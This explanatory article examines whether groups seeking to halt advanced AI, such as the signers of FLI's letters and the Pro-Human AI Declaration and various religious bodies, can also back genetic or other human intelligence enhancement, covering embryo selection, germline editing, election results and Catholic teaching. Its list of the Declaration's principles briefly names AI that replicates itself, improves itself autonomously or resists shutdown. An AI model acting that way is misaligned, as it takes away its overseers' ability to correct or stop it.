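# Political coalitions for AI restraint and their frequent opposition to human enhancement

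## What does the pause-and-enhance plan ask of politics?

The pause-and-enhance plan is a proposal to halt work on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and use the time to raise human intelligence, in the hope that more intelligent people can make AI safe. The two parts of the plan have largely separate supporters. Many groups that want to slow AI, including religious bodies and conservative critics of biotechnology, object to the genetic enhancement of humans, and many technologists who favour enhancement object to slowing AI. Whether one coalition could support both parts depends on what each requires of governments and on what exactly the objectors dislike.

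The plan's best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, who is its president. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering, has written most about the enhancement half. The plan has three steps:

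1. Governments halt the development of the most capable AI.
2. Researchers, doctors and parents raise human intelligence.
3. The abler people who result solve the problem of AI safety.

The halt is an AI pause, which may be temporary or open-ended. It is the strongest form of AI restraint, meaning any policy that slows, limits or halts development of the most capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares direct it at superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, that enhancement cannot simply run alongside the AI race, because even people cleverer than Einstein would need years or decades and would probably fail under the race's time pressure.

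Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on how human intelligence amplification (HIA) might do harm, uses "strong" amplification to mean a gain of roughly 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to work on the alignment problem, the so far unsolved problem of building an AI that reliably wants what its makers intend. They think it can be solved in principle. But they liken today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a real method of making gold from a theory that merely felt like one, and a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to correct it. Enhanced people might catch themselves rationalising. They would also share ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to guarantee in a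 machine. Yudkowsky and Soares consider enhancement the most promising of several options they want explored, and they concede that it may not work out.

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), argues that raising human intelligence would probably lower the risk of extinction, because lowering it would not reduce the risk and it would be odd if the present level happened to be the best one. The argument doesn't estimate how much the risk would fall, and it leaves out the possibility that more intelligent people would also build dangerous AI sooner. A halt to AI development would reduce that danger, which is one reason to combine it with enhancement.

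Timing is also a problem. A child who grows from a selected or edited embryo needs 15 or 20 years to become useful, and Benson-Tilsen grants in his *FAQ* (2026) that genetic methods are "almost totally useless" if an AI capable of taking over the world arrives within 15 years. He still thinks them worth pursuing. If each year carries a 5 per cent chance that someone builds such an AI, he calculates, having a remedy in year 40 instead of year 50 cuts the total risk by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent a year, the gain shrinks to about 1 point. Yet 0.95⁴⁰ is only about 0.13, so even at 5 per cent a year, without a halt, the dangerous AI would come before the remedy about 87 times in 100.

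*New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's appeal to philanthropists, calls a pause or slowdown the top priority but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out". If there is only one way out, he argues, bringing it a year closer is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. The pause would still have to be long. If governments stopped frontier AI development in 2027 and the first enhanced children were born in 2030, the pause would have to last through six American presidential elections before those children turned 20 in 2050.

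### Four routes to higher intelligence

Human enhancement means using technology to raise human abilities above the normal range rather than to treat disease. Advocates discuss four main ways to raise intelligence. Three facts about each one matter to people who object.

| Route | Does it discard embryos? | Do descendants inherit an alteration? | Can anyone buy it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Yes, unless the parents keep the spare ones frozen | No; the child passes on unaltered genes | Yes, in the United States |
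| Germline editing | Yes, in research and very probably in use | Yes | No |
| Gene therapy in adults | No | No | Only for certain diseases |
| Brain implants | No | No | Only for certain medical conditions |

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a clinician typically collects 10 to 20 eggs and fertilises the mature ones, and that after five or six days a few have become blastocysts, hollow clusters of cells ready for the womb. A laboratory can take a few cells from each blastocyst, read the DNA and compute a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many gene variants. The parents choose one embryo and freeze or discard the others. Because selection doesn't change any DNA, the couple might have had the same child without it.

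Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, already sells predictions of embryos' height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, from December 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, and that organisations question the accuracy of such estimates and their clinical use. If 14.3 points is the distance between the highest embryo and the lowest, the best of the ten would be only about 7 points above the batch's average, far short of 30. Benson-Tilsen therefore places his hopes in a stronger method, making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory and putting the cells through repeated rounds of selection or editing before anyone starts a pregnancy. He acknowledges that the stem-cell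 techniques for this still need work.

Germline editing changes the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. The usual tool is Crispr, which cuts DNA at a chosen point so that scientists can try to rewrite the sequence there. In the leading schemes, a technician injects it into the egg with the sperm. Crispr can cut in the wrong place or edit only some of an embryo's cells. Clinicians can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a normal result does not rule out errors in the rest of the embryo. In June 2026 American scientists reported editing embryos with a more precise technique, though they did not intend those embryos for pregnancies, as Dattaro wrote in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* (2026).

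No clinic sells embryo editing, and the companies that hope to are fragile. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio shut down within about a year of announcing plans for gene-edited babies, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in April 2026. A co-founder of Manhattan Genomics then started Origin Genomics, which was still trying to show that editing out disease genes is safe when Stein reported on it in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Intelligence is a harder target than those diseases because a great many genes each influence it slightly.

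Advocates disagree about how much political support medical uses can win for germline editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disorder can avoid it by screening their embryos. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 such disorders, which found that probably fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples for whom screening would be futile. Max Berry, co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, concluded on a slide at the Berkeley Genomics Project's 2025 conference that "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". If he is right, campaigners for legal editing cannot present it for long as a way to prevent disease. Benson-Tilsen expects medical uses to matter more. He argues in the *FAQ* that nearly the same tools serve both purposes and that more parents want healthy children than want brilliant ones, so demand for healthy children will drive development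 of the technology for enhancement. He may be right about the market, but suspicious opponents already fear that medical editing will lead to enhancement in much this way.

Gene therapy in adults edits somatic cells instead of embryos. Somatic cells play no part in reproduction, so the change should end with the patient. Doctors already use it. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, approved Casgevy, a Crispr treatment for sickle cell disease. But gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, and in 2022 a 27-year-old man died of an immune reaction to the virus used to deliver his treatment. Brain implants, which place electrodes in or on the brain, also treat some patients without affecting their descendants. Neither method has been proven to make a healthy adult more intelligent.

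Benson-Tilsen doubts that a method for raising adult intelligence will appear soon. The skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver treatments to the brain, and an adult brain is much less flexible than a child's. Data are also scarce, because an experimenter who treats one volunteer and waits a year gets one data point, whereas geneticists can learn from the genes and abilities of people already alive. For implants, each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take years, and a large gain in intelligence may need several such increases. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he adds an evolutionary obstacle. If intelligence helped our ancestors to reproduce, any change that raises it either has some other drawback or was one that evolution could not produce. Researchers might get round this with stronger selection than occurred in nature,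 or with resources that were unavailable during human evolution. He guesses that adult methods will take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

He advocates the genetic route and describes the *FAQ* as a collection of arguments in one direction, so his pessimism about the alternatives deserves somewhat less weight. Still, anyone who wants to build a coalition is now in an awkward position. People who object to discarding embryos, or to altering people not yet born, could accept a method that enhances adults without giving up a principle, but no such method works yet. The only product on sale promises a few IQ points and leaves parents with embryos to freeze or discard.

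### A prohibition and a permission

AI restraint requires governments to forbid something. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research describes one approach, "Off Switch and Halt", in which states would together develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI, and might later use it to impose a moratorium. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, one capable developer outside the agreement could defeat its purpose. Every state that could host such a developer would therefore have to join the halt and keep enforcing it.

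Enhancement needs governments to permit it, and perhaps to pay for it. American parents can already buy embryo selection, but a rider that Congress attaches to its spending bills every year keeps the FDA from considering trials that involve edited embryos. On another page of the book's website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to investors and scientists, and to policymakers who would write "innovation-positive" regulations. Although one defecting country can wreck the halt, enhancement might need only one permissive country to get started. Undark reports that Berry suggested going abroad to implant edited embryos, and that the start-up Preventive has considered experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

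The two halves also invite different coalitions, because a group can take either side on each.

| | For human enhancement | Against human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| **For AI restraint** | Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen, who want AI halted and people made abler | A religious bioconservative who wants AI slowed and thinks it wrong to choose a child's genes |
| **Against AI restraint** | A libertarian transhumanist who would leave both technologies to the market | A security-minded conservative who wants the nation to win the AI race and to protect human embryos |

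Bioconservatives oppose the technological alteration of human nature, or would limit it tightly, on religious or secular grounds. Transhumanists think people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Either view can follow from a general distrust or trust of powerful inventions, which gives a person reason to take the same side on AI and enhancement. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen need a further premise to treat the two technologies differently. Their premise is that the dangers differ in size, since they expect superintelligence to kill everyone and expect nothing of the kind from a modestly smarter generation. Security-minded conservatives also treat the two differently, but because they think a human embryo has a moral standing that software lacks.

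A group can support a policy, oppose it or tolerate it, and toleration may matter more than either support or opposition. A group supports a policy when it works for it, by signing, lobbying, paying or voting, and opposes a policy when it works to stop it. It tolerates a policy when it does neither. For example, a church that teaches its members that embryo selection is gravely wrong, but never campaigns for a law against it, tolerates embryo selection in this political sense.

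Political toleration helps enhancement much more than it helps an AI halt. A government has to enact a halt, so merely having no objection is not enough. Embryo selection, by contrast, can spread in the United States as long as its critics don't block it. Even the rider on embryo editing lapses unless Congress renews it, so opponents have to keep acting to preserve it, although its lapse would only allow companies to apply to the FDA. Public funding for enhancement, however, requires legislators to vote for it.

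The most demanding arrangement would be a joint platform, in which every member of a coalition endorses both AI restraint and enhancement. Bioconservatives would have to endorse enhancement, and transhumanists would have to endorse a halt to AI development. A looser alliance could ask its bioconservative members to support the halt and tolerate enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for still less. They offer to work with opponents of enhancement on the halt now and argue later over whether augmenting human intelligence should be "illegal or subsidized".

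## Who is calling for AI to be slowed, and what have they signed?

The broadest American alliance for AI restraint already includes opponents of human enhancement. Much of its organising is done by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. FLI has published three public appeals on advanced AI, each with a wider range of signers than the last. The latest includes a sentence opposing people who would alter humanity.

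| Document | Main demand | When the restriction would end | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Mostly researchers and technologists |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Governments prohibit superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Also broadcasters, faith leaders, former officials and actors |
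| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | The same prohibition, plus 32 other principles for AI | On the same two conditions | Also unions, religious organisations, parents' groups and political campaigners |

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

FLI's 2023 letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories would use the time to develop shared safety protocols, and independent regulators would check that future systems were safe to deploy, according to *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed. One of them, Elon Musk, later founded his own AI laboratory, xAI.

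The laboratories did not pause, and six months would have been too short to help anyone who hoped to raise a more intelligent generation in the meantime. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter, explaining in an essay for *Time* magazine that the proposed pause was not enough.

The October 2025 statement replaced the fixed period with conditions. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The first signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), also lists Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the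 conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. FLI reported more than 65,000 signatures in its October 2025 newsletter.

These conditions suit the pause-and-enhance plan much better than a six-month pause does. A prohibition that lasts until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely could easily last the two decades or more that enhanced children would need to grow up, and those children might be the scientists who satisfy the first condition. The second condition, public buy-in, is harder for the plan to meet, because a public that distrusted genetically enhanced researchers could refuse its consent however good their work was. FLI has not said who would decide that scientists agree or how anyone would measure buy-in.

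The statement is also narrower than the 2023 letter in that it would prohibit only superintelligence, whereas the letter would have stopped laboratories from training anything beyond the best model of the day. Under the statement, companies could keep building more capable systems up to whatever line a government drew. Nobody can be sure in advance which training run would cross that line, so a cautious regulator might stop companies well short of it, which would work much like an AI pause, while a lenient one would let most of the race continue.

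### Ninety people in a New Orleans hotel

For the Declaration, FLI wanted people from well outside computer science. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. The document's title page gives the dates as 26 to 28 January 2026. Nguyen (2026) recounts in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and the progressive organisers who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. FLI had tested the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan. It keeps the guest list private.

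FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because companies' size and money tended to let their views dominate such events. In 2017, by contrast, the institute gathered over 100 technology leaders at Asilomar in California to write 23 principles for AI research. Those who endorsed the principles included Musk, Sam Altman (now OpenAI's chief executive) and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long looked forward to humans merging with machines. Excluding the industry in 2026 probably also excluded many of the technologists friendliest to enhancement.

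The guests agreed so quickly that it surprised Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* programme who is now at the campaign group Humans First. Even the least popular position in the Declaration won the approval of 94 per cent of attendees, though FLI had chosen the attendees, which partly explains the figure. Javorsky kept hearing people say that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got AI wrong.

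Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that her union could press lawmakers about child safety on its own, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some allies from the opposing party joined in. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a similar alliance to opponents of enhancement.

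The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out 33 principles under five themes:

1. "Keeping Humans in Charge" contains the prohibition on superintelligence, on the same two conditions as in October 2025. It also rules out AI that replicates itself, improves itself autonomously, resists shutdown or controls weapons of mass destruction.
2. "Avoiding Concentration of Power" opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts, and requires democratic support for major changes to work and society.
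3. "Protecting the Human Experience" covers children's emotional attachment to chatbots, safety tests before release and labels on AI-generated content.
4. "Human Agency and Liberty" denies legal personhood to AI systems and gives people power over their personal data.
5. "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies" makes developers liable for harm, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

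Most of these principles apply only if there is a working AI industry. A government that adopted all 33 would forbid superintelligence and certain dangerous designs, and regulate other AI.

FLI released the Declaration on 4 March 2026 with the backing of more than 40 organisations, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again as individuals, joined by Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, and Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, did not sign, although FLI at first told reporters that it had. The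 signer was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists more than 200 organisations. Some appear twice, and many are tiny. Travel Lemming and the San Joaquin River Club, for example, are unlikely to influence a senator. The unions, evangelical leaders and broadcasters matter more because they can reach many people who have never heard of FLI.

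### Does "altering humanity" include genetic enhancement?

The Declaration's preamble describes a "race to replace" people with machines, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs. It adds that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." That fringe could reasonably be read to include people who hope to raise human intelligence through genetics.

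The surrounding sentences all concern AI and the companies that build it, which suggests a narrow reading of "altering" as merging people with machines. FLI's PDF also links to two outside pages, a YouTube video and Altman's blog post *The Merge*. No other sentence in the document gives an obvious reason to cite the post, so FLI probably means Altman as an example of the fringe. Altman argues in the post that humans and machines have already begun to merge and that going further is "probably our best-case scenario". He writes that people might do it by putting electrodes in their brains, or just by becoming close friends with a chatbot.

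Yet the same post gives some support to a broader reading. Altman predicts that "genetic enhancement is going to happen" and expects humans to be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". He forecasts genetic enhancement more than he recommends it, but a critic who read the post would have good reason to count genetic enhancement among the things FLI was denouncing. "Replacing" is easier to interpret, because some AI researchers welcome successors to humanity or come close to doing so. In *The future of AI*, Sutton proposes that people could view AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development and embrace it with courage and pride.

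How well the word fits depends on the method. Germline editing alters humanity in the most literal sense because it changes people's genes, which embryo selection does not do. Most readers would probably think a national effort to raise people more able than von Neumann altered humanity, whichever method it used. But "humanity itself" suggests the whole species, and one couple's choice of embryo is much smaller in scale.

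All 33 principles govern AI systems or the companies that make and deploy them. None restricts human enhancement or mentions genes, embryos or implants. Two come near the subject. "Right to Grow" bars AI companies from stunting children's physical, mental or social growth, and "Avoid Societal Lock-In" bars AI development from irreversibly limiting humanity's control over its future. A bioconservative could argue against germline editing from either principle, but only by extending it beyond AI. The principles on personal and emotional data would limit what the maker of an AI-powered brain implant could do with its recordings, but would not stop an adult from having one.

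It is also unclear who has endorsed the sentence about altering humanity. In the PDF, only the Future of Life Institute (FLI) signs the preamble, and the signatories are described beneath it as agreeing with "the spirit of the following principles". On a strict reading, Bannon, Rice and the teachers' union have endorsed principles about AI and taken no position on altering humanity. On the website, however, the preamble appears without FLI's signature on the same page as the endorsers' names, so most visitors will assume that everyone listed endorses the whole text.

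FLI's launch release doesn't define the word, and neither do the organisers and participants whom Nguyen interviewed, so the matter remains unsettled. One signer, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, comes close to a definition in Hardin's release, where he accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". He is mainly objecting to machines replacing people, but he blames transhumanism, whose supporters also want to enhance people.

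The ambiguity probably helps the alliance. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute; Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics at a pontifical university in Rome; and *The New Atlantis*, a journal with a long record of criticising biotechnology. If FLI said that "altering" covered embryo editing, it would embarrass Bourgon. If it said the word didn't, it might lose some religious signers who had read the sentence literally. Signers can now campaign for or against embryo editing without breaking any commitment, but turning the Declaration into a joint platform would first require explaining what that sentence means.

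### FLI and the churches

Religious leaders have also acted together on AI without asking for a prohibition. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, reports that 43 of them wrote to Congress asking it not to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws. A coalition called Word & Wisdom led the effort. The signers included the conservative Christian legal organisation Liberty Counsel, the National Association of Evangelicals, the Jewish Earth Alliance and Mormon Women for Ethical Government. They argued that federal pre-emption would shut "communities of faith and conscience" and local lawmakers out of decisions about AI in schools, courts, hospitals and homes.

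The letter defends states' power to regulate, so someone who hopes AI develops quickly could still sign it. It is good evidence that religious groups will cooperate across denominations on AI, but weak evidence that they want a halt. The principle behind it would also protect a state that banned embryo selection.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) employs a liaison to American faith communities, Brian Boyd, and runs a project to help traditional religions voice their hopes and concerns about AI. AI companies are courting the same communities. Anthropic and OpenAI met Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Mormon representatives at a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*. Boyd thought the companies' interest was partly public relations and partly earnest. The Mormon church's handbook already calls AI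 a useful tool for learning and teaching, so FLI cannot assume that organised religion will take its side.

### Who wants a halt, and who wants rules?

Everyone who signed the Declaration has backed a prohibition on superintelligence, at least in spirit, but far fewer are working for one. Pause AI and ControlAI, two groups on the list, exist mainly to campaign for a halt or a ban. The most prominent politician on their side is Sanders, who spoke in September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, an event FLI hosted in Washington for several hundred people. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill with the same two aims. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

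Bannon, who spoke at the same event, wanted the president to slow AI down by executive action because he thought Congress would take too long. He also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips, which would complicate negotiations on the treaty Sanders wanted. Neither has persuaded Trump. A week later, at the United Nations, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

FLI itself now asks for a partial halt. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the institute's president, calls on every country to license AI systems, hold companies liable for harm and bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre also calls on countries to stop development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If governments enforced these measures strictly, progress would slow a great deal,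 but they would still be less than the open-ended halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

Other members of the alliance mostly want rules. Weingarten told Nguyen that FLI's outlook resembled her union's "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools. The Project Liberty Institute, which promotes a more open internet, signed in support of AI that empowers people, but said the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail. Its president, Tomicah Tillemann, also leads the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations that Aguirre helped to found. One of the coalition's projects is to design its own "safe, open, and fair" AI systems. The term "pro-human" can therefore describe efforts to build advanced AI better as well as efforts to stop building it.

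Specialists in AI safety also disagree about whether advocates should persuade developers to stop advancing AI or help the most responsible developers stay ahead, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. Some leaders of AI companies also favour a slower pace, but a developer that intends to stay ahead cannot stop for 20 years.

This division matters a great deal for the pause-and-enhance plan, which depends on the halt and would gain little from labels on chatbots. Child-safety and corporate liability laws are also much easier to pass than a treaty. If Congress enacted them, the teachers, actors and parents in the alliance could reasonably say they had won most of what they wanted, and might lose interest in the rest.

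### What the November 2026 midterms revealed

Two days after the elections, Kleinman (2026), who heads FLI's work on American policy, said in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". He argued that voters in both conservative and liberal states had chosen candidates who ran on regulating AI.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counts $72.3 million of spending by political committees that focus on AI. Committees on the side of safety or populist opposition to AI spent $44.4 million of it, and committees close to the technology industry spent $27.9 million. Two of the populist committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. The industry also lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centres.

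The candidates' results are weaker evidence than they look, because Democrats won by a landslide, and a committee that picks its races well in such a year can win every one without changing the outcome of any. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note that higher shares named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

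Those ballot measures are the clearest sign of what voters will do about AI when asked directly. A vote against a data centre may have more to do with electricity bills, noise or water than with superintelligence, but it can still restrain AI, since developers need the computing power. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If that happened, local voters would have slowed AI without agreeing about its dangers, and developers could respond by building abroad.

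Hashim expects the new Congress to make strong AI legislation much more likely. But Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) note in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different kinds of Democrat won, with little consensus among them on AI, and predict that the pressure to deliver results before 2028 will probably divide them. Democrats also could not pass a halt alone if Trump vetoed it. On Hashim's highest estimates from the morning after the vote, they would hold 261 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need the support of at least 29 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

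## Why do religious bodies that want AI restrained object to human enhancement?

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of teaching to the Catholic Church, is mainly about protecting people in an age of AI, but paragraphs 115 to 128 deal with transhumanism and human enhancement. The Pope signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour.

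### What "disarming" AI means

In his address *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that AI "needs to be disarmed". He compared this with the Church's work for nuclear disarmament, which aims to abolish a class of weapons, but he likened AI itself to nuclear energy, which should be "at the service of all". He wants to free AI from the thinking that makes it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death", but he did not ask for a pause or a ban, and he told his listeners not to fear AI.

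The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* quotes the encyclical's definition of disarming technology. Leo writes that it means preventing technology from dominating humanity, freeing it from monopolistic control and opening it to debate. This too is a demand for control. It might slow AI down, since public debate takes time and a company that lost its monopoly would have less to spend on larger models, but a government could also meet it while its laboratories kept building AI.

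Leo is friendlier with AI companies than FLI, which kept them out of its New Orleans meeting. At the presentation he thanked Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, for coming, and in return accepted an invitation "to walk together". In August, he greeted Catholic legislators whose theme for the year was AI's "Challenges, Chances and Control" (Pope Leo XIV, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026).

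Some Protestant and Jewish leaders asked for more in a joint statement they signed in Rome on 23 October 2025, which Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes at length. They drew a "red line" at superintelligence, which they said nobody should develop until people agree that it is safe, controllable and "desired by the broader public". FLI published nearly the same conditions that month. The signers included Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders, Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and Rabbi David Bashevkin.

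In June 2023, delegates of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They called on civic, industry and government leaders to develop and use AI with "the utmost care and discernment", and hoped to avoid both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection", but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), by Southern Baptist leaders, is guidance for ministers. Of these three groups, only the leaders who signed in Rome have backed anything like the halt that the pause-and-enhance plan needs.

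### Worth without ability

The religious cases against AI and enhancement share the premise that a person's worth does not depend on what they can do. At the presentation, Leo said that nobody can be reduced to "productivity, to cognitive performance, or to mere data". The Southern Baptists resolved in 2023 that human value comes from bearing God's image, not from what people "do or contribute to society". On this view, a machine that outperforms everyone at everything is worth less than any human being, and a genius is worth no more than a person with a severe intellectual disability.

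The premise that people have equal worth does not by itself count against making them more intelligent. Doctors vaccinate children without implying that sick children are worth less. Leo's objection also depends on a claim about what enhancers are trying to do, which he makes in paragraphs 115 to 128. There he objects to the vision behind a technology rather than to technology itself. That vision treats human limits as defects to engineer away, whereas he thinks limits are part of how people flourish.

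Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, explained how this argument ends when he helped to present the encyclical. Leo names women who made history "more human", among them Mother Teresa, Dorothy Day and Marie Curie, and then honours parents, nurses, doctors and volunteers. He concludes that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", "must not be replaced or surpassed" (quoted in Fernandez 2026). An advocate of enhancement could reasonably ask why it would be wrong to want more people with Curie's gifts if she made history more human. Leo would probably answer that he admires what she did with her life, and that the nurses on his list did as much with theirs.

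The International Theological Commission, a panel of Catholic theologians, discusses enhancement at greater length in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, which Pope Leo XIV approved for publication in February 2026. The commission distinguishes transhumanists, who want to perfect human beings, from posthumanists, who doubt that there is a distinct human form worth preserving. It accuses both of an "unrestrained and uncritical" adoption of human enhancement, which suggests that a restrained version might be acceptable. It asks how far people may go in enhancing performance and overcoming limitations but sets no limit, calling only for a balance between what is technically possible and what is "humanly sensible".

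Religious critics therefore need more specific grounds to rule out a particular method. They commonly offer three:

- Embryos are persons, so nobody may manufacture or discard them.
- A child is a gift and not a product.
- Seeking to surpass human limits devalues the weak.

### Embryos as persons

The main Catholic ruling is *Instruction Dignitas Personae* (2008), issued by the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, as the Vatican's doctrinal office was then called. The Congregation taught that everyone must respect an embryo and treat it "as a person from the moment of conception". It asked how a human individual could fail to be a person, though it did not quite define the embryo as one. It also quoted an earlier papal teaching that "the mere probability" that a person is involved is enough to forbid killing an embryo. Advocates of an AI halt argue similarly when they decline to wait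 for proof that superintelligence would be fatal.

The Congregation also explicitly condemned embryo selection. It held that parents who test embryos and implant the one they prefer are choosing between human lives by their qualities, and it classed the destruction of the rest as abortion. It condemned selection for sex or "other particular qualities" as well as selection against disease. The Congregation rejected freezing the spare embryos too, because it thought freezing was incompatible with the respect owed to embryos.

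Leo has repeated the teaching in terms that closely fit polygenic scores. In June 2026 he said that no doctor should decide on the life of an embryo "on the basis of laboratory algorithms", according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Warns No Doctor Should Ever 'Decide On the Life'* (2026). The Catholic press had already applied the teaching to intelligence. When Nucleus Genomics launched embryo screening for more than 900 conditions and traits, including intelligence, CNA's *New U.S. embryo screening firm raises specter of ‘designer babies’* (2025) reported that the Church considers such screening a violation of human dignity.

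One reply is that many embryos also fail to implant after ordinary conception. The Congregation answered that IVF clinics foresee and intend many of their losses. This is a good answer where a clinic throws away a healthy embryo, but it does not explain why believers show so little alarm about natural losses, which would be a medical catastrophe if each embryo were a person. Believers may just be inconsistent, however. A more direct reply is that an embryo can still split into identical twins for about two weeks, so it is hard to say which individual was present at conception. That weakens the claim that a person exists from the first moment, but someone who thinks a mere probability of personhood is enough to protect an embryo can still object to destroying it.

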